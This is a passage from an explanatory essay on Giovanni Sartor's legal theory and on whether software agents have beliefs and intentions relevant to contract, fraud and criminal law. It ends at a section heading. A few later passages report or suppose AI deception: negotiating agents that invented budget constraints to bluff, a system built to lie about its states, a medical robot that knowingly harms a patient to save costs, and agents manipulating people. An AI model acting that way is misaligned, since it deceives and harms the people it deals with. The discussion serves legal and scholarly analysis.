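# Giovanni Sartor's "Legal Reasoning" and the Legal Status of Software Agents

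## The 2005 treatise: legal reasoning as practical reasoning

Giovanni Sartor is an Italian legal theorist whose work combines jurisprudence and artificial intelligence. According to the Centre for Digital Society's *Giovanni Sartor* page, he has a doctorate from the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, has worked at the Court of Justice of the European Union and Italy's National Research Council, and held the chair in jurisprudence at Queen's University Belfast. He is now a professor at the University of Bologna and the EUI, teaching legal informatics, the study of computing in and for the law.

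At Bologna, Sartor is based at CIRSFID, a research centre for legal philosophy and legal informatics that is now a unit of ALMA AI, the university's institute for artificial intelligence. The *Giovanni Sartor* page of Católica Law, a Lisbon law school where he also teaches, lists him as the unit's coordinator. The University of Bologna's *AI for law and governance* page lists Laura Sartori and Monica Palmirani instead, so they have probably succeeded him.

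Two of Sartor's works matter most here. The earlier, Sartor (2005), *Legal reasoning*, is a treatise of more than 800 pages that explains how lawyers think by explaining how anyone thinks about what to do. The later began as an EUI working paper, Sartor (2006), *Cognitive automata and the law*, and its final version, Sartor (2009), *Cognitive automata and the law*, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. The article argues that some programs have beliefs and intentions that the law should take into account, although they have no rights or duties of their own.

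The programs in question are software agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as negotiating a purchase, without the user reviewing each step. In artificial intelligence, an "agent" is anything that can act autonomously, while in law it is someone who acts on behalf of another, as an estate agent does for a seller. Sartor uses the broad AI sense but points out that both meanings fit, because these programs act autonomously and on someone's behalf.

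The treatise is the fifth volume of *A Treatise of Legal Philosophy and General Jurisprudence* (Pattaro, Rottleuthner and colleagues, 2005), a reference series that its publisher describes as the first multivolume treatment of the field. The series later added a historical half, and Enrico Pattaro and Corrado Roversi edited its twelfth volume in 2016.

### One ability behind all legal reasoning

Legal theorists have disagreed for centuries about what lawyers do when they reason. Natural lawyers hold that valid law must conform to reason, while positivists hold that it must come from somebody with the power to make it. Formalists see judges as deducing results from rules, but realists doubt that the rules have much influence on those results. Sartor wanted a more basic account of legal reasoning. His thesis is that it is one application of practical rationality, the broader human ability to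 process information so as to reach an appropriate decision about what to do.

Romeo (2006), in *Il cognitivismo giuridico di Giovanni Sartor*, a long critical essay that quotes the book's definitions at length, traces this approach to Sartor's background in artificial intelligence. Researchers had spent decades trying to make computers reason like lawyers. If legal reasoning consisted only of logical operations on symbols, a suitably programmed machine should have managed it as well as any jurist. If lawyers used only formally valid legal texts and rules of inference, a database of those texts with an inference engine should have been enough. Neither had worked by 2006. On Romeo's reading, any adequate theory of law must include whatever the machines lacked.

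Sartor begins by dividing cognitive states into epistemic ones, which represent how things are, and conative ones, which guide action. Epistemic states include percepts (what the senses deliver) and beliefs. To believe a proposition, in the book's sense, is to adopt it as a basis for further thoughts and choices. This does not require certainty, and even a hypothesis adopted only to investigate further counts as a belief. The definition is based on what a belief does for its holder and makes no reference to what believing feels like.

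### From liking to wanting

Conative states come in four kinds, each producing the next. A liking is an attitude for or against something. A desire is a liking that has settled on a goal. An intention is the state of having determined that a certain action is to happen, and a want is the impulse to perform it now. Three reasoning schemas, which Romeo reproduces, connect them:

- Desire adoption: liking A, and believing that A is achievable, is a reason for desiring A.
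- Teleological inference: desiring A, and believing plan B to be a good enough route to it, is a reason for intending both to achieve A and to carry out all the instructions in B.
- Want adoption: having the intention to do A now is a reason for wanting to do A.

Sartor's running example is buying ice cream. Someone who likes ice cream and believes it is available comes to desire some. There is a shop round the corner and a better one further away. The near shop is good enough, so the person adopts the plan of going there and forms the intentions it contains, to walk over and to buy. Later the person looks at their watch, sees that it is time to go, and feels the impulse to get up. At this last stage, Sartor writes, "rationality must abandon the scene", because there is no time left for reasoning.

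The second schema is the most important. It requires a sufficiently good plan rather than the best one, which is how people with limited time have to choose. It also yields a commitment. One may rationally drop the intention to buy ice cream because something more important has come up, but it is irrational to keep the intention and fail to act on it, unless a stronger intention stands in the way. Sartor calls the content of an intention an instruction, which specifies who is to do what under which conditions. Some instructions concern outward behaviour. Others, including many legal rules, are cognitive and direct the reasoner to adopt a mental state, for instance to accept a certain proposition whenever certain facts hold.

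### Conclusions that new information can undo

Very little of this reasoning is conclusive, and Sartor does not think it should be. He calls a reasoning schema conclusive if anyone who accepts the premises can always accept the conclusion, whatever else they know. "All Ys are Zs, and x is a Y, so x is a Z" is conclusive. A schema is defeasible if one should sometimes reject the conclusion while still accepting the premises. Adding "normally" to the first premise makes the syllogism defeasible. For example, people who sign contracts normally owe what they promised, and Anna signed a contract promising money, so Anna owes the money. If we then learn that Anna is twelve, we should reject the conclusion, even though both premises are still true.

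Logicians often reserve the word "valid" for inferences that preserve truth. Sartor objects that most good thinking would then count as invalid. Following the philosopher John Pollock, he lists everyday inferences that don't preserve truth. We see a red book and conclude that there is one, remember a meeting and conclude that it happened, see a series of black crows and conclude that all crows are black, and assume that a computer is still on the table where we left it last night. Any of these inferences can go wrong, but nobody could live without them. Defeasible reasoning lets an agent act on partial information. It also gives inquiry a structure, since the agent can look for whatever would defeat a provisional conclusion, then for whatever would defeat the defeater, until the result is stable.

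A later chapter, *Defeasibility in Legal Reasoning* (Sartor 2013), distinguishes two forms of defeat. A rebutting reason supports the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting reason breaks the link between premise and conclusion. For example, learning that a witness who reported seeing a red car is colour-blind gives us less reason to think the car was red, but no evidence that it was another colour. If the medical record showing the colour-blindness turns out to be someone else's, the original inference is reinstated. Trials have a similar structure, in which one side establishes the normal conditions for a claim, the other looks for an exception, and the court must decide at the end even though the information is incomplete.

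Sartor gives three reasons for not using probabilities, the standard tool for incomplete information. First, there is often no sensible way to get the numbers. For example, someone who knows only that John or Mary was driving the car has no basis for saying 40 per cent John and 60 per cent Mary. Second, probabilities seem to make no sense for practical states, because it is unclear what it would mean for a desire or an intention to be 70 per cent probable. Third, people facing uncertainty tend to pick one alternative, reason from it as a hypothesis, and keep the others in reserve, rather than assign numbers and compute.

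### Turning intentions into beliefs

Sartor opens the book's third chapter, *The Doxification of Practical Reasoning* (2005), by restating the division between theoretical reasoning, which ends in beliefs, and practical reasoning, which ends in intentions. He insists that practical reasoning can be as rational as theoretical reasoning, then shows how it can be carried out through theoretical reasoning. He calls this doxification, from the Greek *doxa*, belief. The reasoner stores the belief that a plan deserves adoption instead of the intention to carry it out. Believing that a goal deserves pursuit leads the reasoner to believe that the plan deserves adoption, which replaces the step from desiring the goal to intending the plan. Believing that a mental state deserves adoption is a reason for adopting it, so these beliefs can lead back to intentions.

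The detour separates the question of which desires and intentions a person has from the question of which ones the person ought to have, and only the second question is open to argument.

Sartor's most detailed example is Mary, a cook in a kindergarten during an outbreak of food poisoning. She wants to protect the children and believes that cooking kills the germs, so she adopts the policy of never serving uncooked food. To apply it, she has to know when food is uncooked. Because her concern is the children's health, and she believes that 150 degrees Celsius kills all the germs, she adopts a cognitive instruction to accept that food is uncooked whenever it has not been heated above 150 degrees. She does this instead of consulting a dictionary or speculating about the essence of uncookedness. When a dish arrives that has not reached that temperature, she first concludes that she shall accept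 that it is uncooked, and from this she concludes that it is uncooked.

Repeating the first of those steps at every meal is tedious, so Mary stores a shortcut that gives the same result: food is uncooked whenever it has not been heated above 150 degrees. From then on, her inference looks like any inference about matters of fact. An observer might even say that a new fact has come into being, a rule by which insufficient heating *makes* food uncooked.

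Law is full of rules with this form. *Validity As Bindingness* (Sartor, 2006), a working paper on legal validity, gives the example that paying for a favourable public decision amounts to corruption. If such rules are compressed policies, then a dispute about where they apply is a dispute about their purposes. Someone who asks whether a dish heated to 140 degrees is "really" uncooked should be asking about germs. In another example from the same paper, a lawyer who thinks that interrogators may inflict pain on detainees can either define torture narrowly or argue that some torture is permissible. An opponent has to resist both arguments, because the function of the concept is to connect conditions to consequences.

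### Bindingness, and what makes a norm true

A mental state, or its content, has what Sartor calls "bindingness" when a rational reasoner ought to adopt it. This "ought" concerns good thinking and is not yet a legal or moral obligation.

People who believe that an instruction is binding tend to project it onto the world. They move from "one shall compensate those whom one has damaged" to the idea that doing damage creates an obligation, much as a cause produces an effect. This is harmless as a mental convenience, but it becomes a problem when someone asks what makes such a belief true. As Romeo explains in setting out the argument, the believer's matching intention cannot be enough, because then a change of mind would change the truth, and two people with different information could hold opposite norms and both be right. Sartor also doesn't want to say that norms exist the way stones do.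 But if nothing corresponds to normative beliefs, as the Scandinavian legal realists held, then the daily work of judges and advocates is irrational.

He responds by defining the truth of a norm in terms of ideal reasoning. A mental state is inferentially justifiable to an agent who would keep it after drawing inferences perfectly from the states the agent already has. It is rationally justifiable if it would also survive a perfect search for new ideas and a perfect check for coherence, without new evidence. It is cognitively justifiable if it would survive a perfect inquiry that included all the relevant evidence. Finally, he drops the reference to a particular agent and calls a mental state justifiable when any rational agent would maintain it after an optimal inquiry. A norm is true when adopting it is justifiable in this last sense.

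The step from "this agent" to "any rational agent" assumes that perfect inquirers converge. Sartor concedes in a footnote that one may doubt this, since two reasoners who start from different mental states might reach different conclusions even if neither makes a mistake.

*Validity As Bindingness* applies the idea to law. A police officer who stops a speeding car uses the speed limit without questioning it. Sometimes, though, a reasoner has to ask whether a norm may support a legal conclusion at all. For Sartor, calling the norm legally valid means answering yes. This requirement applies to reasoning, not to action. The norm "Any person has a right to express his or her opinion" can be binding and still be outweighed by public safety in a particular case, but a judge must take it into account. Because belonging to the law consists in being binding, nobody can first establish that a norm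 belongs to the law and then ask whether it binds. People's belief that a norm is binding is not enough to make it so.

The account helps explain the dispute between H. L. A. Hart, who held that the racial laws of Nazi Germany were legally valid, and Gustav Radbruch, who denied it. On Sartor's view, they shared a concept of validity but disagreed about what makes a norm one that a judge should reason with. If Hart had meant "issued by the proper procedure" and Radbruch "not intolerably unjust", they would have had no disagreement, and Sartor considers that a caricature of the dispute.

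### Legal logic and legal positions

The second part of the treatise is about formal logic. The series contents given by Pattaro and colleagues list chapters on classical logic, then on actions, obligations and permissions, then on "potestative" concepts, which concern legal powers, and finally on models of argument. The basic model of argument is the argumentation framework, which consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. An argument can stand despite an attack if other arguments defeat the attacker, so the framework formalizes defeat and reinstatement.

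Obligations and powers are examples of legal positions, the standings that the law assigns to people. If someone buys a bicycle on credit, the buyer's duty to pay and the seller's right to payment are the same relation, described from each side. A power is the ability to change legal positions by one's own act. The buyer and seller used their powers when they made and accepted an offer, which created the duty and the right. Unlike a duty, a power cannot be breached, only used or left unused. Sartor distinguishes deontic norms, which lay down obligations and permissions, from constitutive norms, which confer a status, such as being a citizen or a legal person.

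### Romeo's objections

The treatise seems to have drawn few full reviews for a book of its size, and Romeo's essay is the most useful for testing its argument. Sartor has continued this line of work, and the University of Bologna's *Giovanni Sartor* page lists a 2025 handbook chapter on argumentation in AI and law.

Romeo, then at the University of Chieti-Pescara, admired the book and expected it to become a milestone. His first complaint is that it does not allow for error in its conclusions. Sartor insists that reasoning works on material from processes that nobody controls or fully understands, such as perception, recognising faces and grasping language. These processes are fast and indispensable (relying on reason alone, Sartor writes, "would produce death or madness"), but imprecise. Romeo argues that if the inputs contain error, so do the outputs, and that the theory should treat any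 normative conclusion as at best probably optimal. He thinks even defeasible reasoning treats its conclusions as exact.

As stated, this seems too strong. Sartor defines justifiability by what a perfect inquiry would preserve, but real inquiries are imperfect, so an actual reasoner can always be wrong. Defeasible conclusions are also provisional by definition. *A sufficientist approach to reasonableness in legal decision-making* (Sartor 2009) argues that a reasonable legal decision need only be good enough, not optimal. This fits the example of the nearby ice-cream shop better than it fits a perfect inquirer.

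A narrower criticism survives. The theory allows for error but cannot express that one provisional conclusion is far less certain than another. Sartor's conceptual reason for refusing probabilities also looks weak on his own terms, even if it may be odd to give an intention a probability of 70 per cent. Doxification turns the intention into a belief that a plan deserves adoption, and justifiability gives that belief a truth condition. One can then ask how probable it is that an optimal inquiry would uphold the belief. Sartor's other two reasons, that the numbers are often missing and that people do not think this way, still hold, but they are practical rather than conceptual. Romeo himself saw nothing to prevent a hybrid of the two approaches.

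Romeo's second objection is more fundamental. Sartor locates rationality in the mind, not the brain, and a mind already contains much that came from outside, through culture, education and propaganda. This makes it hard to tell whether a pattern of reasoning belongs to the individual or to the surroundings that shaped the individual. Romeo observes that natural scientists also use defeasible inference, but they check their results against an external world, and it is unclear what the corresponding check on a mind would be. If outside information has corrupted a person's likings, every desire, intention and plan built on them can be monstrous even when the reasoning is flawless. Romeo's example is Nazism, under which the persecution of the Jews seemed rational to people who had absorbed the reasons they were given.

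Sartor can answer that an optimal inquiry considers all the relevant evidence and tests the whole for coherence, and that much propaganda would fail this test because it depends on false beliefs. This answer covers hatreds based on falsehoods, but not obviously someone who has the facts right and whose likings are cruel to begin with, which makes the footnote about different starting points a serious concession. The treatise closes this gap by affirming "our faith in the objectivity of rationality", a phrase that Romeo quotes at the head of his essay and clearly distrusts. He would rather base the law on trust, which evidence can correct.

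Brożek (2023) has since moved further from Sartor's starting point. *A New Perspective on Law's Rationality* explored the hypothesis that all human decisions are intuitive, even those people ponder consciously, and that people's social environment makes their decisions more or less rational. If this is right, a theory of legal reasoning should not start with the individual mind. Sartor's schemas might still describe how lawyers justify their decisions to one another, but they would not explain how lawyers reach them.

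## How Sartor argues that software has beliefs and intentions

Many legal concepts depend on what someone thinks or wants. Parties to a contract intend to make it, a mistake is a false belief, fraud means causing one, and malice is a kind of intention. By 2009, programs were making contracts that no human reviewed. Sartor asks how the law should apply these concepts when a program acts.

One solution is to remove mental notions from the law, so that contracts would no longer require will and mistakes would no longer require a false belief. Sartor rejects this because legal judgments would then clash with people's sense of justice, which often depends on what someone knew or meant. Another is to keep the existing rules for humans and write separate ones for machines, based only on outward behaviour. He thinks this would complicate the law and give different results in similar cases. He proposes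 instead to interpret cognitive concepts broadly enough to apply to some artefacts as well.

Sartor expects three objections. Some lawyers would say that the law deals only with behaviour, because a judge cannot look into anyone's mind. Sartor replies that this confuses the evidence with what it is evidence for. For example, a court treats the act of buying a gun as evidence of an intention to kill. Others would say that recognising a machine's cognitive states treats machines as equal to people. But Sartor asks only whether those states can affect the rights and duties of humans and companies, which they could do even if the law gave the machine no protection. Finally, some might object that jurists would need a theory of mind, and philosophers, psychologists and neurologists have not agreed on one. Sartor says he needs only some "rather superficial considerations" that respect common sense,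 and he takes his framework from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett distinguished three stances we can take to explain or predict what a thing does. In the physical stance, we use the thing's physical condition and the laws of nature. For example, we can predict that a stone or a mobile phone dropped from the Tower of Pisa will be moving at about 5 metres per second after half a second.

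Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will do what it is for. A person who presses the button on a lighter expects a spark without knowing how the lighter works. The stance fails when the design is bad or the object is damaged, and then we have to look at the parts to find, for instance, a programming error or a loose connection. The stance also works for organisms, because evolution tends to preserve organs that help them survive and reproduce.

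When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will act on those beliefs to pursue those goals.

Sartor imagines playing against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. To use the physical stance, he would need to know the electrical condition of every component. From the design stance, he knows that the programmers wanted it to play well, but not which move it will make. Even a programmer who helped build such a system cannot work out its next move by running through the code mentally. He does better to assume, as he would of a human opponent, that Deep Blue wants to win, knows which moves are available, and will take a piece if the exchange favours it.

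Software agents put most people in this position. A user rarely knows how the program works, and the other party usually cannot see its code, let alone study it during a negotiation. One of Sartor's examples is an animated shop assistant that leads a client round a virtual antiques shop, asks what the client needs and proposes terms. The client can make sense of this behaviour only by assuming that the assistant is using what it knows to pursue the goals it was given. Someone who assumes an agent is rational can still allow for its known weaknesses, as we do with people.

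### Interpretation or internal state

This leaves open whether the program really has beliefs or it is just convenient to talk as if it did. Sartor sets out both readings. On the first, to have a belief is to behave in a way that an observer can explain by ascribing the belief. He imagines two draughts programs that make the same moves in every position. One calculates which move is likely to lead to a better position, while the other looks up its move in an enormous table. On this reading, anyone who ascribes cognitive states to the first program must ascribe the same ones to the second.

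On the second reading, cognitive states are particular conditions inside the system, and behaviour is only a clue to them. Sartor defines two kinds:

- An internal state is a belief that a situation exists if the system adopts it in response to such situations, and if having it helps the system behave as those situations require.
- An internal state is a goal if the system tends to bring about a certain result while it has the state, and abandons or modifies the state once it has achieved the result.

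A shopping program meets the definition of having a goal if it searches for the goods described in its task queue until it has bought them, then deletes the description. An online shop's record of a buyer's name counts as the shop's belief about who is buying, because the recorded name tends to vary with the identity of the person ordering and enables the shop to treat that person as the other party to the contract. A buyer who types a false name has deceived the shop, and a court could apply the ordinary rules on deception, at least by analogy. Sartor notes that jurists in most countries were reluctant to take this step, so legislators had to pass special laws on computer fraud.

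Sartor needs the word "tends" because a belief usually tracks the facts but can be false. If a state were a belief only when the matching situation had produced it, there could be no false beliefs and nobody could deceive a website. Sartor does not say how often a state may be wrong before it stops being a belief, and leaves that problem to the philosophical literature.

Sartor thinks the law need not choose between the readings. Systems usually behave as if they had beliefs because they have internal states of the kind he describes. The readings also suit different people, since a counterpart sees only the program's behaviour, while someone who can inspect the program can check its internal states. But his draughts programs show that the readings can diverge. The program with the table has to register the position of the pieces before it can look up a move, so it arguably has beliefs about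 the board, but it is much harder to find a state in it that amounts to the goal of winning. This would make no difference to an opponent, though it could matter to a court deciding whether a program caused harm on purpose.

### Consciousness, companies and mixed systems

The philosopher John Searle held that all mental activity is conscious or could become so, which would rule out beliefs in software. Sartor answers that we would then have to give up the intentional stance towards everything that isn't human, unless we made the notion of consciousness trivial. He prefers to define beliefs and goals without reference to consciousness, which he treats as a richer notion that may apply only to humans.

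Sartor also distinguishes direct from reflexive intentionality. An entity has direct intentionality if others can explain its behaviour by ascribing cognitive states to it. It has reflexive intentionality if it can also see itself as having beliefs and goals, and can try to live up to that view of itself. Sartor ascribes reflexive intentionality to humans and their organisations but not to animals or software agents. In his view, a program can make a contractual offer without having a sense of duty, if we can explain its message by supposing that it intends to produce a legal result and believes that the message will do so.

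The reply to Searle shows that his view has unwelcome consequences, but not that it is wrong. Searle could accept them and say that talk of a chess program's desires is only a useful metaphor. This may not matter much for legal purposes, because a definition of belief can work well in contract law even if it leaves out something important about minds.

Companies fit the broader definition. We might explain Microsoft's decision to release a new version of its operating system by saying that the company wants to reduce piracy and expects certain market trends, without knowing which employees have those aims and expectations. Sartor therefore rejects both the theory that a company's agency is a fiction and the theory that it comes only from legal rules. The same reasoning covers mixed systems. In an online business, the managers set the strategy but don't know the individual prices, employees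 set the prices but don't know which customers are buying, and the software concludes sales without access to the strategy. The business as a whole can intend to make a contract and know its terms, even if none of its parts does.

### What the stance cannot settle

Sartor applies the intentional stance widely. He is willing to say that a plant produces toxins because it knows that a parasite is attacking it, or that a virus changes its protein coat to resist antibodies. The entity need not plan, because reinforcement or evolution can also fit its behaviour to its objectives. He considers the stance mistaken only for things that cannot adapt their behaviour to an objective, such as the sea or the wind. His definitions of belief and goal are also broad, and a thermostat comes close to meeting both.

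Nobody thinks that a plant's knowledge should affect a contract, so the stance cannot by itself make a cognitive state legally relevant. The argument also depends on delegation, the user's decision to entrust the program with a task that requires gathering information and choosing. The stance identifies what the user has delegated, but it supports only the claim that software *can* have cognitive states in a sense that the law could use. The case for using them has to be made separately for each rule.

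The article's reference list omits the 2005 treatise, which is mentioned only in the author biography at the end, but the two works share several ideas. Both divide cognitive states into epistemic and conative ones, treat intentions as commitments, and define belief by what it does for its holder. This definition of belief is easy to extend to software. However, the article uses neither doxification nor bindingness. A reasoner who asks which of its own goals deserve adoption also needs something like reflexive intentionality, which Sartor denies to software agents. By his own account, then, they seem to fall short of the treatise's full practical reasoner.

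### Criminal intent

Criminal law is a harder test, because intent there can decide whether someone deserves punishment. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, divide the mental element of an intentional crime into cognition and volition. They break cognition, meaning awareness of the relevant facts, into perceiving the surroundings, understanding the situation and projecting what will happen next. They argue that some AI systems can do all three, again using Deep Blue as an example.

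Lagioia and Sartor's account of volition uses the belief-desire-intention model, which computer scientists developed from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. A program built on this model stores beliefs and goals separately and has a library of plans, each with conditions for starting and dropping it. Its intentions are the plans it has selected. Lagioia and Sartor describe a bot with 15 minutes to find a music track at the lowest price. When the time is up, it forms the belief that a certain seller is cheapest and the intention to buy from that seller.

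To prove such an intention, an investigator could inspect the program, using the 2009 definitions of belief and goal. But the relevant configuration may be gone, or unreadable if the system is a deep neural network. The investigator could also ask the system to report its internal states, but someone may have built it to lie. Lagioia and Sartor therefore add a third method, which criminal courts already use for people. A court can presume that offenders intended the results of their acts if they acted with full awareness and the results were foreseeable and highly likely. This presumption is reasonable for people because we know a lot about how their foresight and intentions go together, but we would need separate evidence of that connection in a new kind of system.

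Lagioia and Sartor's main case is the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that two artists launched in 2014 to make one random purchase a week on a darknet market, with a budget of $100 in Bitcoin. The artists exhibited the results in St. Gallen, Switzerland. The bot's purchases included fake designer jeans, 200 cigarettes and ten ecstasy pills. Swiss prosecutors seized the bot and the pills, then dropped the charges three months later because of the public interest in the questions the exhibition raised. Lagioia and Sartor conclude that the bot performed the external act of buying drugs. But a random choice is poor evidence of an intention to buy them, so they also consider variations in which the bot has the required mental states. Even then, it would not be criminally liable unless the law gave it duties of its own, and they regard punishing AI systems as speculative for now.

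Lagioia and Sartor argue that a program's intent matters even if only humans can be punished, because intentional harm is a distinct kind of malfunction. Suppose a medical robot gives a patient a drug that causes a fatal allergic reaction. If the robot did not know about the allergy, preventing a repetition requires giving it better information or a narrower task. If it knew, and gave the drug to save the cost of treatment, it would be enough to stop it from adopting such plans. Intent also matters when the plan fails. If a nurse notices the drug in time, there is no damage to compensate, but the robot is still dangerous. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, places Lagioia and Sartor among the "moderates" in this debate, in contrast to "expansionists" such as Gabriel Hallevy.

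Some definitions of intent do not require a library of plans. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes that an action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A program that learns from rewards might meet this definition without planning, although the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

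### Language-model agents

Today's software agents mostly run on large language models, which have no labelled stores of beliefs and goals. Philosophers disagree about whether such systems have beliefs and intentions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) holds that if we can explain a system's behaviour only by treating it as an agent, this is at least good evidence that it is one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have genuine intentionality. It points out that a model's words could refer to things in the world without the model meaning anything by them.

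Sartor's definition of belief is also hard to apply to language models in practice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a model's beliefs change easily with the context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An investigator would therefore have to establish whether an internal state tracked the facts or only the role the model was playing.

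Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, try to avoid the question. They agree that the intentional stance has become a practical necessity, but they treat legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a property of minds. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (Virginia, 1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious intention. Gervais and Nay also respond more directly to Searle, who argued that a computer's apparent intentionality derives from its designers. They reply that the law has never required intent to be original, and that a corporation's intent is openly derivative too.

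They support this with two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working server while the researchers introduced failures such as missing software and permission errors. Across 50 trials, it never substituted a different objective, even when it gave up. It succeeded most often under the most severe conditions, which forced it to abandon its approach and try something new. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and always reached agreement. They invented budget limits and cost constraints to gain an advantage, although nobody had told them to bluff.

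The server experiment shows that the agent kept a goal someone else had assigned, which is all that the first half of Sartor's definition requires. The bluffing is more significant because the agents chose that means themselves. Both results need independent replication, because an AI coding agent designed and ran most of the work, and Norm Ai's *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* presents the research with Gervais as the company's own. Gervais and Nay look at whether the people who deployed the AI were reckless. They don't ascribe criminal intent to the AI itself, because they think punishment requires someone who can be meaningfully blamed.

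Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring intentionality by degrees. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then average the scores. They estimate that a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant would score about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest of five levels and calls for safeguards such as a lawyer's approval of key clauses. They have not yet validated the test, and the average can hide a low score on one criterion. A system with scores of 4, 0, 4, 4 and 3 would also get 3.0 despite having no foresight, and foresight is often what a court most needs to know about. Their proposal usefully treats intentionality as something developers can adjust, for example by limiting a system's memory or its freedom to start new tasks.

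Many legal scholars prefer to attribute intent to humans rather than software. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) calls generative models agents but denies that they have mental states, and suggests that their outputs may rest indirectly on the intentions of their makers or operators. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly looks to the designer's indirect intent, and observes that courts have been cautious about AI agency. Its examples are decisions that an AI cannot be an inventor, which have little bearing on whether a program can intend to deceive someone. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns against a "duck test" under which software counts as a legal agent because it looks and acts like one. By contrast, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which cites Sartor's article, considers it outdated to describe such systems as machines that simply respond to their programming,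 since they can already deceive and manipulate people.

Ayres and Balkin offer the clearest alternative to Sartor in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*. They say that current AI agents lack intentions in the human sense, and worry that people could escape liability by using them wherever the law requires intent. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) gives the example of defamation. A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove actual malice, which nobody can show in a language model that makes up a false story. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold the people and organisations behind the system to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that the system intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

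Objective standards are close to the separate, behavioural rules for machines that Sartor rejected in 2009. They work well when a program harms someone, because a court can ask whether its developer or user took enough care, but they are less useful when the program is the victim. If a buyer gives an online shop a false name, how careful the shop's owner was does not determine whether the buyer committed fraud. The court has to decide whether the buyer deceived anyone, and the software may be the only candidate.

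## What an agent's beliefs and intentions change in contracts and liability

When someone orders from an online shop, the sale is usually binding even if nobody at the shop has read the order. Sartor cites two early rules that allow this. Under a 2005 UN convention, a contract can be valid even if no person reviewed the messages that formed it. A US model statute, which only two states had adopted by 2009, holds people to what their software agents do "even if no individual was aware" of it. Neither rule explains why users are bound by what their software does, and the reason matters when something goes wrong.

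### Why the contract binds the user

Many lawyers explained contracts made through software by comparing the program to a telephone. On this view, the user has already decided what to do and the software only transmits the decision. Balke and Eymann (2008), in *The Conclusion of Contracts by Software Agents*, describe this as the most widely accepted view among legal authors. Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, found a similar idea in the electronic-commerce laws of the late 1990s, which treated devices as extensions of the people using them. Kerr doubted that the devices of the time could form the intention a contract requires, and proposed borrowing from the law of agency, which governs people who make contracts for others.

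The telephone comparison fits these programs poorly because people use them to avoid making each decision themselves. Neither the user nor the programmer can want a particular contract that they have not foreseen, and requiring them to foresee it would defeat the purpose of the software. The comparison can also be unfair to the user because, as Balke and Eymann point out, it lets the other party knowingly take advantage of a message that is obviously the result of a programming error.

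Sartor bases the user's obligation on cognitive delegation instead. The user chooses to leave the decision to the program and lets potential counterparties know this. Because of that choice, the contract binds the user, even if the user didn't want or foresee its terms. Using a computer as a calculator is different. A shopkeeper who relies on a total that the computer added up wrongly has made a mistake, and the law can deal with it as usual. When the software itself concludes the sale, there may be no human mistake for the law to consider.

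One could accept that the user is bound but deny that the software's cognitive states matter. The Italian jurist Natalino Irti described automated deals as "exchanges without agreement". If that is right, a court should look only at the messages and their conventional meaning. Sartor concedes that this gives the same result as his approach in the vast majority of cases, because a counterpart can normally take an offer at face value. The results differ when the message is misleading and the counterpart knows it. For example, someone might ask an agent to forward a string of words that happens to read as an acceptance. A court that looked only at the messages would find a contract, but on Sartor's view there is none, because the agent did not intend to accept and the other side knew that.

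### A gold ring for 20 euros

Sartor's main example is a seller whose agent offers old jewellery online at prices based on weight, age and material. The expert who compiled the stock database mistakenly listed item 25, a gold ring, as gold-plated silver. The agent offers it for 20 euros, a reasonable price for silver, and a buyer accepts. The photograph beside the offer clearly shows the words "solid gold 18 K".

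If a software agent can have beliefs, this one offered the gold ring for 20 euros because it mistakenly believed the ring was silver. The buyer could have noticed the mistake, so the seller can have the contract set aside, as if a human shop assistant had made the same error. If software cannot have beliefs, the agent made no mistake. The offer and acceptance were both valid, and the buyer keeps the ring at that price.

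If the photograph had not shown the mark, the buyer would have had no reason to suspect an error, and the contract would bind the seller on either view. The contract would also bind the seller if the agent had known that the ring was gold and priced it at 20 euros to attract customers.

However, the expert made the first mistake, and the agent only relied on it. A court could treat the expert's error as the seller's own and set the sale aside without deciding whether software has beliefs. The seller may never have thought about item 25, but companies are often held responsible for mistakes by their staff and advisers. The example would be stronger if the database were correct and the agent had misread it, because then no human would have believed that the ring was silver and only the agent could have made the mistake.

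Under Sartor's rule for deceit, a court should ask whether somebody deceived the user if the user fixed the term, or misled the agent if the agent chose it. If the buyer had planted the false entry in the database, the deceit would have affected the price of the ring, which the agent chose, but not the pricing policy, which the seller fixed.

### The agent that must resell before reporting back

Sartor also considers an agent that moves to an online financial marketplace, where it buys and sells shares without contacting its user. Under Italian law, a contract is concluded when the acceptance reaches the person who made the offer. If the agent only carries messages, an acceptance has to reach the user, or at least the user's computer, before the purchase is complete. The agent could not resell the shares until then, which would make fast trading impossible. If we treat the agent like a human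 representative, the acceptance only has to reach the agent.

The UN working group that prepared the 2005 convention rejected the comparison between software agents and human sales agents. It held that the person on whose behalf a computer was programmed should be responsible for its messages, because a tool "has no independent volition of its own". Sartor agrees that the comparison is imperfect, since a human sales agent can be personally liable and software cannot. But he argues that both are given cognitive tasks, which can justify treating them the same way on particular legal points.

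The trading example supports only a modest version of this argument. A marketplace could solve the problem with a rule that a message counts as reaching the user when it reaches the user's agent, without deciding what the agent believes or intends. The ring example is a better test because its result depends on a false belief.

### Whose knowledge counts when algorithms trade

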